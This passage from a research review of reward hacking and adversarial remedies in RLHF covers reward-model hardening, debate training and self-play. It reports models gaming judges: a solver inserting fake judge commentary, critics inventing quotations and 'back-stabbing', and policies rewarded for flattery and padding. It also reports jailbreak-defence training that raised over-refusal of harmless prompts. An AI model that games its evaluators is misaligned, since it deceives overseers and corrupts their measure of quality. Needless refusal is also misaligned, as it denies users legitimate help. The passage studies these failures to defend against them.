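Detection transferred well between flattery and padding, which looked nearly the same in the reward model's internal representation, but poorly to and from programming. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs of good and hacked answers covering 13 patterns of hacking, and found severe failures on some patterns. Its analysis suggests that hacking involves several directions in a reward model's internal representation, so here too a detector that has learned one could easily miss the rest. It proposes a repair that edits the reward model's last layer and needs no adversary.

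Beigi and colleagues also report that the protection itself transfers. An Auditor trained on flattery cut the average answer from 347 tokens to 178 and the gaming rate from 61.3% to 48.2%. The drop in length is impressive, but the Auditor may have contributed little to the drop in gaming, because ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty reached 48.5% and the audited policy was also trained with that kind of penalty.

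Exploitation generalised more readily than detection did. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%, although its training did not reward flattery. A defence against known exploits may therefore face new ones that develop from them.

### Training on small edits

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, replaces the trained attacker with mechanical changes to text. During training, the reward model receives answers with misspelled or repeated words, tokens swapped to raise the score, or an unrelated sentence inserted. If r(x,y′) is the score of the edited answer, the loss includes the penalty

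max(0, r(x,y′) − r(x,y))²

The penalty is zero if an edit lowers the score and the square of the increase if it raises the score. Developers don't have to guess which of two answers is better, because random damage almost never improves an answer. The assumption that they can label attacks without knowing the true reward is therefore much safer here than in Adv-RM. However, the method covers only a narrow range of errors, which excludes padding and flattery because they are not forms of damage.

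Tamber and colleagues then attacked the resulting three-billion-parameter reward models. In most attacks, a search program made up to 512 edits to a rejected answer and succeeded if the edited answer scored higher than the preferred one. Their combined training mixed several kinds of edit with small perturbations of the model's numerical input.

| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, combined training |
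|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Token swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The combined training left out only one attack in the table, the swaps suggested by a language model, and that attack still nearly always succeeded. It did need more edits, 83 on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues chose a large budget to compare models by the number of edits, and they warn against reading the high success rates as a failure of the training. Even so, the results only weakly support the premise that a repair carries over to new exploits.

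They also trained eight-billion-parameter policies on both kinds of reward model. The policies trained on the hardened model drifted less from the reference model. An AI judge preferred their answers in 46% of comparisons and those of the policies trained on the ordinary model in 43%, with the rest tied. A stronger KL penalty widened the lead slightly, to 46% against 40%.

These gains are real but are weaker evidence about hacking than they seem. Even the policy trained on the ordinary reward model beat the untrained model by 55.5% to 39.2%, so hacking had not yet made it worse than its starting point. The measurements do not track quality through training, so they do not show whether it peaked and then fell. Less drift does not prove more variety either, because a policy that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence of only 0.69 from a reference model that gives that answer half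 the time. Tamber and colleagues did not measure diversity, and no independent group appears to have repeated the policy experiment.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need neither an attacker nor new examples. Their method, AdvPO, starts from the fact that a reward model's last layer is a simple weighted sum. The rest of the network turns an answer into a list of numbers e(x,y), and the score is φ·e(x,y), where φ is a list of weights. The preference data determine φ only roughly. AdvPO therefore considers every set of weights within a confidence region around the estimate φ̂ and trains the policy on the least favourable one:

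max over π, min over φ of E_π[φ·e] − E_ref[φ·e] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the average score of some acceptable reference answers, which stops the method from being too pessimistic. The region contains every φ for which √((φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂)) is at most b. The matrix M summarises the answers in the preference data and is large in directions that those answers cover well.

The inner minimum has an exact solution. If g is the difference between the policy's average e and the reference answers' average e, the objective becomes

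φ̂·g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

An invented example with two features, useful content and length, shows the effect of the middle term. Suppose φ̂ gives each feature a weight of 0.5, b is 2, and the diagonal of M is 100 for content and 4 for length, because the labellers' answers varied a lot in content and little in length. Adding one unit of content earns 0.5 points and incurs a penalty of 0.2. Adding one unit of length also earns 0.5 points but incurs a penalty of 1. The policy therefore adds content and leaves length alone, even though nobody labelled a padded answer as bad.

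This replaces labels with the assumption that the true weights lie in the region. The theorem behind the region assumes an infinitely wide network, but real networks are finite. It also assumes that the labels follow the true reward. If labellers consistently choose flattering answers, more data shrinks the region around the wrong weights, and the worst case within it still rewards flattery.

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on dialogue and on summarising Reddit posts. People helped to judge the answers because GPT-4's judgments depended too much on the order of presentation. AdvPO won 31% and lost 20% of the dialogue comparisons with ordinary RLHF, and won 75% and lost 18% of the summarisation ones. Much of the summarisation lead came from AdvPO's use of reference answers. When ordinary RLHF used them too, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, which is a fairer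 estimate of what the worst-case reward adds.

Zhang and colleagues consider the order of the two steps important. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the reward model adapts to a policy that maximises its current score, so at each step the policy is still optimised as if that score were accurate. AdvPO instead puts the pessimism in the policy's objective.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) considers the worst-case error in the reward model separately for each answer. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its score is above the average for the prompt, so an error does harm when it lifts a bad answer above that average. The method calculates an answer's margin, the smallest change in the reward model's parameters that would move the answer to the other side of the average, and gives answers with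 small margins less weight in the policy update. If only the last layer can change, the margin is the answer's lead over the average score divided by the distance between its e (the input to the last layer) and the average e. If two answers both lead by 0.5 points but their distances are 1 and 10, their margins are 0.5 and 0.05. Ono and colleagues report better win rates than their baselines in most cases on two benchmarks.

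### An imitation term as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose any reward model but make it pay for contradicting the human comparisons:

max over π, min over r of E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + η · L(r)

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, η is its weight, and E_base[r] is the average score of answers from a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. The adversary can lower the scores of answers unlike any in the data with almost no increase in L(r), because no comparison contradicts the lower scores.

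This game can be solved without a reward model. Liu, Lu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For a fixed r, the best policy is the exponential formula from the first section, and its value is β log Z. Solving that formula for r gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the baseline term cancels β log Z and leaves −β · E_base[log π] plus a constant, which is the loss for imitating the baseline answers. The same substitution turns the Bradley–Terry loss into the DPO loss. The game therefore reduces to DPO plus supervised fine-tuning, which they call regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

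Their simplest example has three answers with true rewards of 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c, and a single comparison in which a beat b. DPO trains the policy to stop giving b, but the comparison provides no information about c, so a policy that gives a half the time and c half the time minimises the loss. With the imitation term, the policy gives a every time. Adjusting the KL weight in DPO cannot do this, because it changes only the size of each example's gradient, while the imitation term changes the direction.

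The guarantee holds only relative to policies whose answers the data cover well. The bound on the policy's shortfall in true reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves it. In experiments with two families of seven-billion-parameter models, RPO scored higher than DPO on standard chat benchmarks. Two other teams had proposed similar imitation terms in 2024 without this theory, which gives the term some independent support.

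### What pessimism does to variety

Worst-case rewards can slow mode collapse for as long as the data are scarce. In the 60/40 example, the popular answer leads by 0.405 points and the reference model gives both answers equally often. Suppose AdvPO uses the reference model's own answers as references, and let u be its deduction for a policy that moves entirely from one answer to the other. The deduction grows in proportion to the size of the move, so it simply reduces the lead to 0.405 − u. With β = 0.1, the policy's share for the popular answer is

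| Uncertainty u | Share of the popular answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.6% |
| 0.405 or more | 50% |

The deduction leads the policy to keep both answers while the reward model's estimate of which one most people prefer is still uncertain. More comparisons shrink u, and the policy goes back to giving the popular answer nearly every time, even though a minority still prefers the other one.

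AdvPO's deduction also depends only on the policy's average e. A policy that writes long and short answers in equal numbers can have the same average as one that always writes medium ones, so the method neither penalises nor rewards the variety. Methods that deduct for uncertainty on each answer separately would penalise both the long and the short answers if the data covered neither.

RPO can itself narrow the policy. In the example with three answers, it avoided the bad answer c by putting all the probability on a. If people had liked c as much as a but no labeller had compared it, RPO would still have removed it, because the adversary uses the worst-case reward for anything the data leave out.

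## Debate, attack and self-play as two-player games

An attacker looks for a reward model's errors before the policy trains against that model. In debate training, the adversary is a critic that argues against each answer just before a judge scores it, so developers don't have to know the judge's weaknesses in advance. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They hoped that a judge who could not check an answer alone could still follow an argument about it, and that true answers would be easier to defend than false ones.

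Early experiments tested whether training models to debate helps the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue over two possible answers to questions about a text, and judges became more accurate. Judges did not become more accurate when a single model was trained to persuade them unopposed, a setup called consultancy. The researchers assigned the sides, so debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time. An experiment like this can't show whether debate training improves the answers a policy gives when it is free to choose.

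### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests this directly. The policy was a supervised fine-tuned model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, much as a future model might surpass the older model that supervises it.

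The problems came from a private set of competition mathematics problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues used the answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run with verifiable rewards. Throughout training, they could check the judge's verdicts against the known answers on problems the policy had not trained on.

In the baseline, a solver writes a solution and a judge decides whether its final answer is correct. In debate, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, and the judge reads both. The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r, so a 6–2 vote gives the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model trains in both roles, with a different prompt for each. Both players reason in text that neither the judge nor the opponent receives.

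A critic helps if it widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers to the same problem. For example, a judge working alone might accept a correct solution 90% of the time and a slick but wrong one 85% of the time. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, being right raises the expected reward by only 0.05. If the critic's arguments cut these rates to 80% and 40%, the difference grows to 0.40. The critic doesn't have to be honest, as long as real errors are easier to attack than imaginary ones.

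In a blog post of the same title, the team compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie during training because they discard it at deployment and keep only the solver's first answer.

### What debate preserved

Kenton and colleagues measure the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

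TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

For example, suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. If the solver learns to sound more convincing without solving more problems, the judge might accept 69 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.93, while the MCC falls to 0.33. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking.

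In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward kept rising, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The table gives peak accuracy on the validation problems.

| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
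| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the real answers, but the gain was only two points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, though they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Avoiding the later decline is more useful than reaching a higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training the baseline.

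Slower training may explain part of the difference. Debate ran at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to learn exploits in the same number of steps. A baseline trained at the lower rate would separate the effect of debate from that of the learning rate. But when the team played earlier and later versions of the solver and the critic against each other, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, so a lack of training time alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

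### Impersonating the judge

The baseline solver learned to insert fake judge or critic commentary into its solutions. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

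The commentary spread to the responses to almost every prompt, like the word "galactic" in the stories of Baldo and colleagues, so it reduced variety as well as accuracy. Debate kept the solver from developing the same habits, so it may prevent the sameness that comes from a shared exploit. However, Kenton and colleagues did not measure diversity, and a competition problem has only one right answer.

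This kind of trick spreads because it works on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of the problems, the run with verifiable rewards overfitted badly, while the judge-trained baseline's reward on new problems fell much less. They infer that fooling a judge generalises more easily than doing mathematics. This is worrying for mixed training sets, because a few exploitable prompts might teach the policy a habit that it uses everywhere.

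The critic also conceded less often as training went on. Its usual prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received less reward for conceding. It learned to point out skipped steps, which persuaded the judge, and to quibble about ambiguous wording, which seldom did.

Even when the team told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because correct answers were the easier way to win. The test is mild, since a prompt is much easier to undo than a learned habit.

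### When the critic fools the judge

In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and accuracy collapsed. This fits the reward-gap account of debate. If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both get zero reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. They think debate training without such limits leads to judge hacking by default. However, a short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle error, so the limit also makes the critic less useful. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

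The team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The baseline solver hacked this judge very quickly. Debate resisted hacking for longer, and adding a rebuttal by the solver raised accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

The transcripts make this result less reassuring. The critic bluffed the weakened judge by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues call the gain a tentative positive sign for extra rounds but say these were not the behaviours they had hoped for.

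They also used the known answers to reward a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions itself learned to do so reasonably well, so the model could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble persuading the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too noisy, for the critic to learn from.

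### Why a second team found worsening exploitation

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, debated before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a public set of competition questions. In the longer debate format, the proposer gives a solution, the critic attacks it, the proposer replies, and the critic responds last.

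With the weaker judge, the proposer's accuracy rose more than under consultancy but less than with verifiable rewards. But the judge got much worse after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, which Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab".

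The training method may explain why the proposer kept improving even though the judge was rejecting its correct answers. For each problem, the method ran eight debates and credited each proposal with its reward minus the group's average. A trick that lowers every proposal's reward by the same amount therefore cancels out. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns more on average than a wrong one.

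Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the player. The critic's reward rose because it misled the judge, which would show up as a falling MCC. The proposer's answers improved, so it was not hacking under the usual working definition. A developer who keeps only the proposer might accept this, as the DeepMind team says it would, but would have to hope that the critic never becomes persuasive enough to erase the remaining gap.

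Both teams thus found that a critic tends to exploit the judge. They differ on whether debate can still keep the judge reliable, and several features of the experiments could account for that:

- Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed each turn 768 tokens, or several hundred words.
- In the longer formats, the solver had the last word at DeepMind and the critic had it in the other experiment. Wells and colleagues consider the critic's last word an important flaw.
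- The DeepMind judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. The other judge assessed the validity of the whole proposal, and the critic's favourite complaint was that the proof was incomplete.
- According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model had already nearly mastered its problems, so the other team had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. A critic that wins only by attacking, and meets mostly correct solutions, will mostly learn to attack correct solutions.

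Nobody has varied these one at a time. The judge's ability probably matters as well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy only when the weak judge was above a certain capability level. Wells and colleagues also tried a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters. Its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, and the debate runs that used it were no longer distinguishable from those with consultancy or verifiable rewards.

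Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. They don't claim that either method is better. Their strongest evidence is for the critic's tricks, which they found with both judges and in the transcripts. They suggest penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both players make their final statements at the same time, but they don't know whether these changes would work or only lead to subtler tricks.

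### Whether the critic has to learn

Debate might work because a critic learns alongside the solver, or just because the judge reads a critique before deciding, in which case adversarial training adds little. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, compared these two explanations using best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. On coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs, optimising the solver against a fixed critic did about as well as optimising both players. More rounds of debate reduced over-fitting to the judge, consistent with the DeepMind result for a weakened judge.

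Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the debater and critic together, because in their preliminary runs debate against a frozen critic did no better than the baseline.

Different optimisation methods may explain the conflict. Sampling can only select behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can build up behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Impersonating the judge in nearly every answer is probably an example of the latter. A fixed critic may therefore handle familiar tricks but fail against ones the solver develops later. If so, training the critic alongside the solver would be worthwhile only under heavy optimisation, which is also when reward hacking is worst. Settling this would take a full reinforcement-learning run with a frozen critic and otherwise identical settings.

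### Attackers that rewrite the prompt

Other two-player methods train models to refuse harmful requests even when a user disguises them. An attacker rewrites prompts, and the policy, here called the defender, must respond properly to the rewritten versions.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which gives the attacker both harmful and harmless requests. The attacker must keep a request's meaning while misleading the defender about whether it is harmful. It wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. The two players' rewards are not exact opposites, because an attacker in a strictly opposed game could win by making the defender write gibberish. The players also have separate weights, unlike the solver and critic in debate, because Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write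 the attacks would be unsafe as a defender.

On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the attack success rate against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 31.6% to 4.7%, and the model's general ability barely changed. For a Llama model, the rate fell from 25.0% to 7.4%, but its compliance with harmless prompts on one test also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, use no judge during training. They start from stored pairs of a good and a bad answer and reward the attacker for a rewritten prompt x′ by

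log[π_def(bad|x′) / π_def(good|x′)] − α · log[π_ref(bad|x′) / π_ref(good|x′)]

The attacker therefore looks for prompts that make the defender (π_def) favour the bad answer, and its score is reduced if the reference model would favour it too. The defender then trains on those prompts with DPO. For Mistral-7B, the share of harmful outputs fell from 5.88% to 0.43%. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 20.0% to 40.9%, compared with 29.3% after ordinary DPO. The team acknowledges that it has not tested the effect on helpfulness.

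These results matter for safety, but they are not evidence about mode collapse. Attack success rate measures only how often attacks produce harmful answers, so a policy that gave the same one-line refusal to every request would get a perfect score. Neither team reports a measure of response variety in its main results.

These results are not evidence about reward hacking either. An attacker of this kind searches for prompts on which the policy misbehaves, but it treats the judge's verdict or the stored labels as correct, so it does not look for errors in the judge. To show that training had reduced hacking, the researchers would have to compare the training reward with an independent measure of quality and find that the two agreed for longer. If anything, the rise in refusals suggests more hacking, since a narrow measure of harmlessness improved while the model became less useful to people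 with innocent questions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues say that their attack reward prevents reward hacking because it needs no external classifier. Attack success was mostly lower with their version than with one that uses a learned reward model, for example 11.25% against 22.50% for plain harmful requests. Their defence is therefore stronger, but this doesn't show that the other version had exploited its reward model.

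### One answer or two

On reward hacking, Paulus and colleagues claim that a judge is harder to exploit if it compares two answers instead of scoring one. They tested this against a judge that scored each answer separately, with the higher score deciding which answer won. The table gives results for the Qwen model. Lower is better for the two attack rates, and higher is better for Arena-Hard, a test of general answers.

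| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 55.5 |
| Judge compares two answers | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3 |
| Judge scores one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3 |

The separate-scoring version had better reward curves on validation prompts and worse results on these tests, which is what reward hacking would look like. But Paulus and colleagues point out that the two curves came from different judges, so they can't be compared. The separate scores may also have been less accurate from the start, even if nothing exploited them. The researchers don't claim that scoring in pairs is always better.

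In a preliminary experiment at DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues showed a judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it chose and 0 to the other. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked a baseline judge that read one solution at a time. The experiment matched the total number of judgements between the two setups but had no held-out problems.

The kind of task may explain the disagreement. On a mathematics problem, two solutions are often both right or both wrong. If a solver is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, this happens in 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). The judge must still choose one, so it chooses on style or confidence, and when both are wrong, one still gets full reward. A judge that reads a single solution can reject both. With two replies to a harmful request, one is usually somewhat safer or more useful than the other,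 even if neither is ideal. Comparing pairs would then help where quality comes in degrees and hurt where answers are either right or wrong, but nobody appears to have tested this on both kinds of task with one judge.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback as an alternative to scoring answers with a reward model. The game is between two policies. A preference model estimates the probability that one answer beats another, and the goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy beats on average. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a KL penalty. At each step, it raises the probability of answers that tend to beat the policy's current answers.

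A reward model puts all answers on one scale, so it cannot represent group preferences that form a cycle. For example, there are three kinds of answer to the question about sleep: a short list (a), a detailed page (b) and a reply that first asks what the trouble is (c). Of the users, 30% rank them a, b, c; 40% rank them b, c, a; and 30% rank them c, a, b. Each user's ranking is consistent, but 60% prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a.

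A player who always gives the same answer in this game can be beaten by another answer. The equilibrium policy gives answer a 40% of the time, b 40% and c 20%. Against this policy, each answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so neither player can gain by changing policy.

A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would score b at about 0.13, c at 0 and a at −0.13. If the reference model produces all three equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces b about 75% of the time and a about 5%. At β = 0.01 it produces b practically always, although 60% of users prefer a.

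Adding a fourth answer can eliminate the variety. If 51% of users prefer it to each of the other three, it is a Condorcet winner. The result from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* then implies that the policy gives the fourth answer every time, even though preferences among the other three form a cycle.

An equilibrium that mixes answers also doesn't have to reflect what people want. In the example, 30% of users like c best, but the policy gives it 20% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* counts a solution as preserving diversity if it gives more than one answer a nonzero probability. This is a weak requirement. If the majorities were 51% for a over b, 51% for b over c and 80% for c over a, the equilibrium would meet it while giving b about 94% of the time.

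Munos and colleagues' version keeps a KL penalty, which changes the picture somewhat. At its equilibrium,

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π⋆) / β)

In the 60/40 example with an evenly split reference model, the popular answer's chance of winning is 0.1 higher than the other's, whatever the opponent does. At β = 0.1 the popular answer's share is therefore 73%, compared with 98.3% under ordinary RLHF. This drop is mostly due to a change of units and doesn't show that self-play remedies mode collapse. The two answers differ by 0.1 in winning probability but by 0.405 in reward score, so the same β acts about four times as strongly in self-play. At β = 0.01, the popular answer's share rises above 99.99%.

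In practice, the policy may not settle at the equilibrium. In the circular example, the best reply to a policy that always gives a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a, so the policy could cycle between answers, as it can against a discriminator. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that simple self-play may have limited stability, and adds a step that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. It proves that the final policy then converges, not only the average policy over training.

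Measurements of variety are harder to find than theorems. The closest comes from a different kind of self-play, in which a model sets and solves its own reasoning problems without human preferences. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the policy's entropy fell throughout training in models of three and seven billion parameters. It fell more slowly in the smaller model when the researchers stopped training the role that sets the problems. They suggest that training two roles in one model doubles the pressure on it. If so, self-play could speed up the loss of variety, but entropy also falls when a model gets better at finding the right answer.

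Self-play doesn't protect against reward hacking if the judge is wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models through self-play on school mathematics problems, using the models as their own judge without showing the judge the correct answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy in a hidden check against the correct answers stayed at 20% in all three runs. An equilibrium under that judge would be a policy whose wrong answers no other policy could make more convincing.

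## Remedies that use no adversary

Training an opponent takes a lot of compute, and the opponent can fail in its own ways. Critics may make unsupported claims, and attackers may repeat the same gibberish. An adversary is worthwhile only if a simpler change to the reward, data or objective would not work as well. The remedies in this section do not train an opposing model, although two of them include a worst-case calculation. Adversarial methods often use such remedies too. For example, Juneja and colleagues use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to keep their error-writing model from repeating itself.

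### Raising the KL penalty

The easiest remedy is to raise β, the strength of the KL penalty, but this also limits improvement. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer one point above all others. The optimal policy gives it more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1, 45% at β = 0.5, and only 23% at β = 1.

The penalty also works the same way whether a response earns its higher reward through quality or through padding. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a well-tuned penalty prevented a steep fall in true reward, but the policy ended only slightly better than it began. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method because a higher β keeps the policy closer to a model that people like less.

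*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the conflict between correctness and variety in small bigram models, which predict each token from the previous one alone. Models trained with a weak penalty (β = 0.02) produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but their entropy collapsed. The bigram model that best covered the target distribution produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. Bigram models cannot represent the target, so training has to favor one goal over the other. The conflict should be milder in large language models, which are more flexible.

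### Caution where comparisons are scarce

Another remedy, which researchers were testing in 2023 and 2024, is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues argued that such ensembles help against over-optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded more cautiously, in the title of their paper, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

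Suppose three reward models score a padded answer 3.0, 2.8 and 0.4. A developer who trains on the lowest score removes most of the incentive to pad. But if the labellers tended to choose longer answers, all three models may score it near 3, and using the lowest score won't help. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker has the same weakness, because it also relies on disagreement between reward models. Using the lowest score can also reduce variety, since a low score from one model is enough to discourage an original story.

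Using the lowest score in an ensemble means using the worst case over a few reward functions, so by a broad definition it involves an adversary. So does the method in *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025). The paper traces reward hacking to answers that appear in few comparisons. A bad answer may win its only comparison by luck, and training then promotes it. Training may also make the policy worse than it was at the start, when a good answer loses its only comparison. Such luck is common, since under the Bradley–Terry model an answer whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of the time.

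A KL penalty does not solve this. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three possible answers in which DPO has at least a 10% chance of scoring more than 0.15 below the best available policy on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds at every penalty strength β, even though the best policy is not far from the reference model.

POWER, a method by Rashidinejad and Tian, trains the policy on the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons, and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that gives long answers less weight. As with the regularised preference optimisation of Liu, Lu and colleagues, the game between policy and reward function reduces to a single loss that combines a DPO-like comparison with imitation of the chosen answers. POWER finds the best policy in the constructed case where a bad answer wins by luck. It still fails when a good answer loses by luck, so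 Rashidinejad and Tian add a second step, dynamic labels.

A preference label normally stays at 1 throughout training. With dynamic labels it drifts towards the value at which the policy would stop changing:

new label = (1 − γ) · old label + γ · (s − q) / (p − q)

Here p is the share of labellers who chose the first answer, q = 1 − p, s is the policy's current preference for that answer, and γ sets the speed of the drift. Suppose p is 0.8 and the policy starts at s = 0.5. The label drifts towards (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.5, where learning stops. If the pair is common in the data, the policy reaches s = 0.8 before the label has moved far, and the formula then gives 1 again. If the pair is rare, the label approaches 0.5 before the policy has moved far, and the policy stays near s = 0.5.

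Rashidinejad and Tian tested the combined method, POWER-DL, on eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models in four settings. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 13.0 points higher than DPO's in one setting and 4.5 to 6.3 points higher in the other three. It scored best on ten of the twelve measures they report for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They say the gains are larger when the comparisons come from other models, because hacking is then more likely. This pattern is clear on their smaller dataset, but on the larger one the AlpacaEval gains over DPO were about the same either way.

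These are scores for finished models, so they do not show whether a proxy reward rose while quality fell. The main results do not measure variety either, and the entropy bonus may do little to preserve it. For two answers of equal length L whose rewards differ by 0.405, as in the 60/40 example, POWER's optimum for a fixed reward favours the better one by a factor of exp(0.405 · L/β). With β = 10 and answers of 100 tokens, that is 57 to 1, about the same as ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1. The ratio grows with answer length.

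### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, the method of Baldo and colleagues, leaves the reward model alone and corrects the policy's habits as they appear. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits among the answers that scored above average for their prompt, since those are the ones that training reinforces. It then describes each habit in a sentence or two that a judge can check on a single reply. At most one new penalty joins the list each time. A second language model checks every training answer against the list, and the reward becomes

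r(x,y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that the answer triggers)

A penalty is removed from the list once no sampled answer triggers it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, including ones for asking several questions at once, lecturing the patient on why a technique works, and using filler openings such as "Okay, so". The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties until a penalty covered that habit.

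The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. Scores range from 1 to 6 on the counselling benchmark and from 0 to 100 on the story benchmark.

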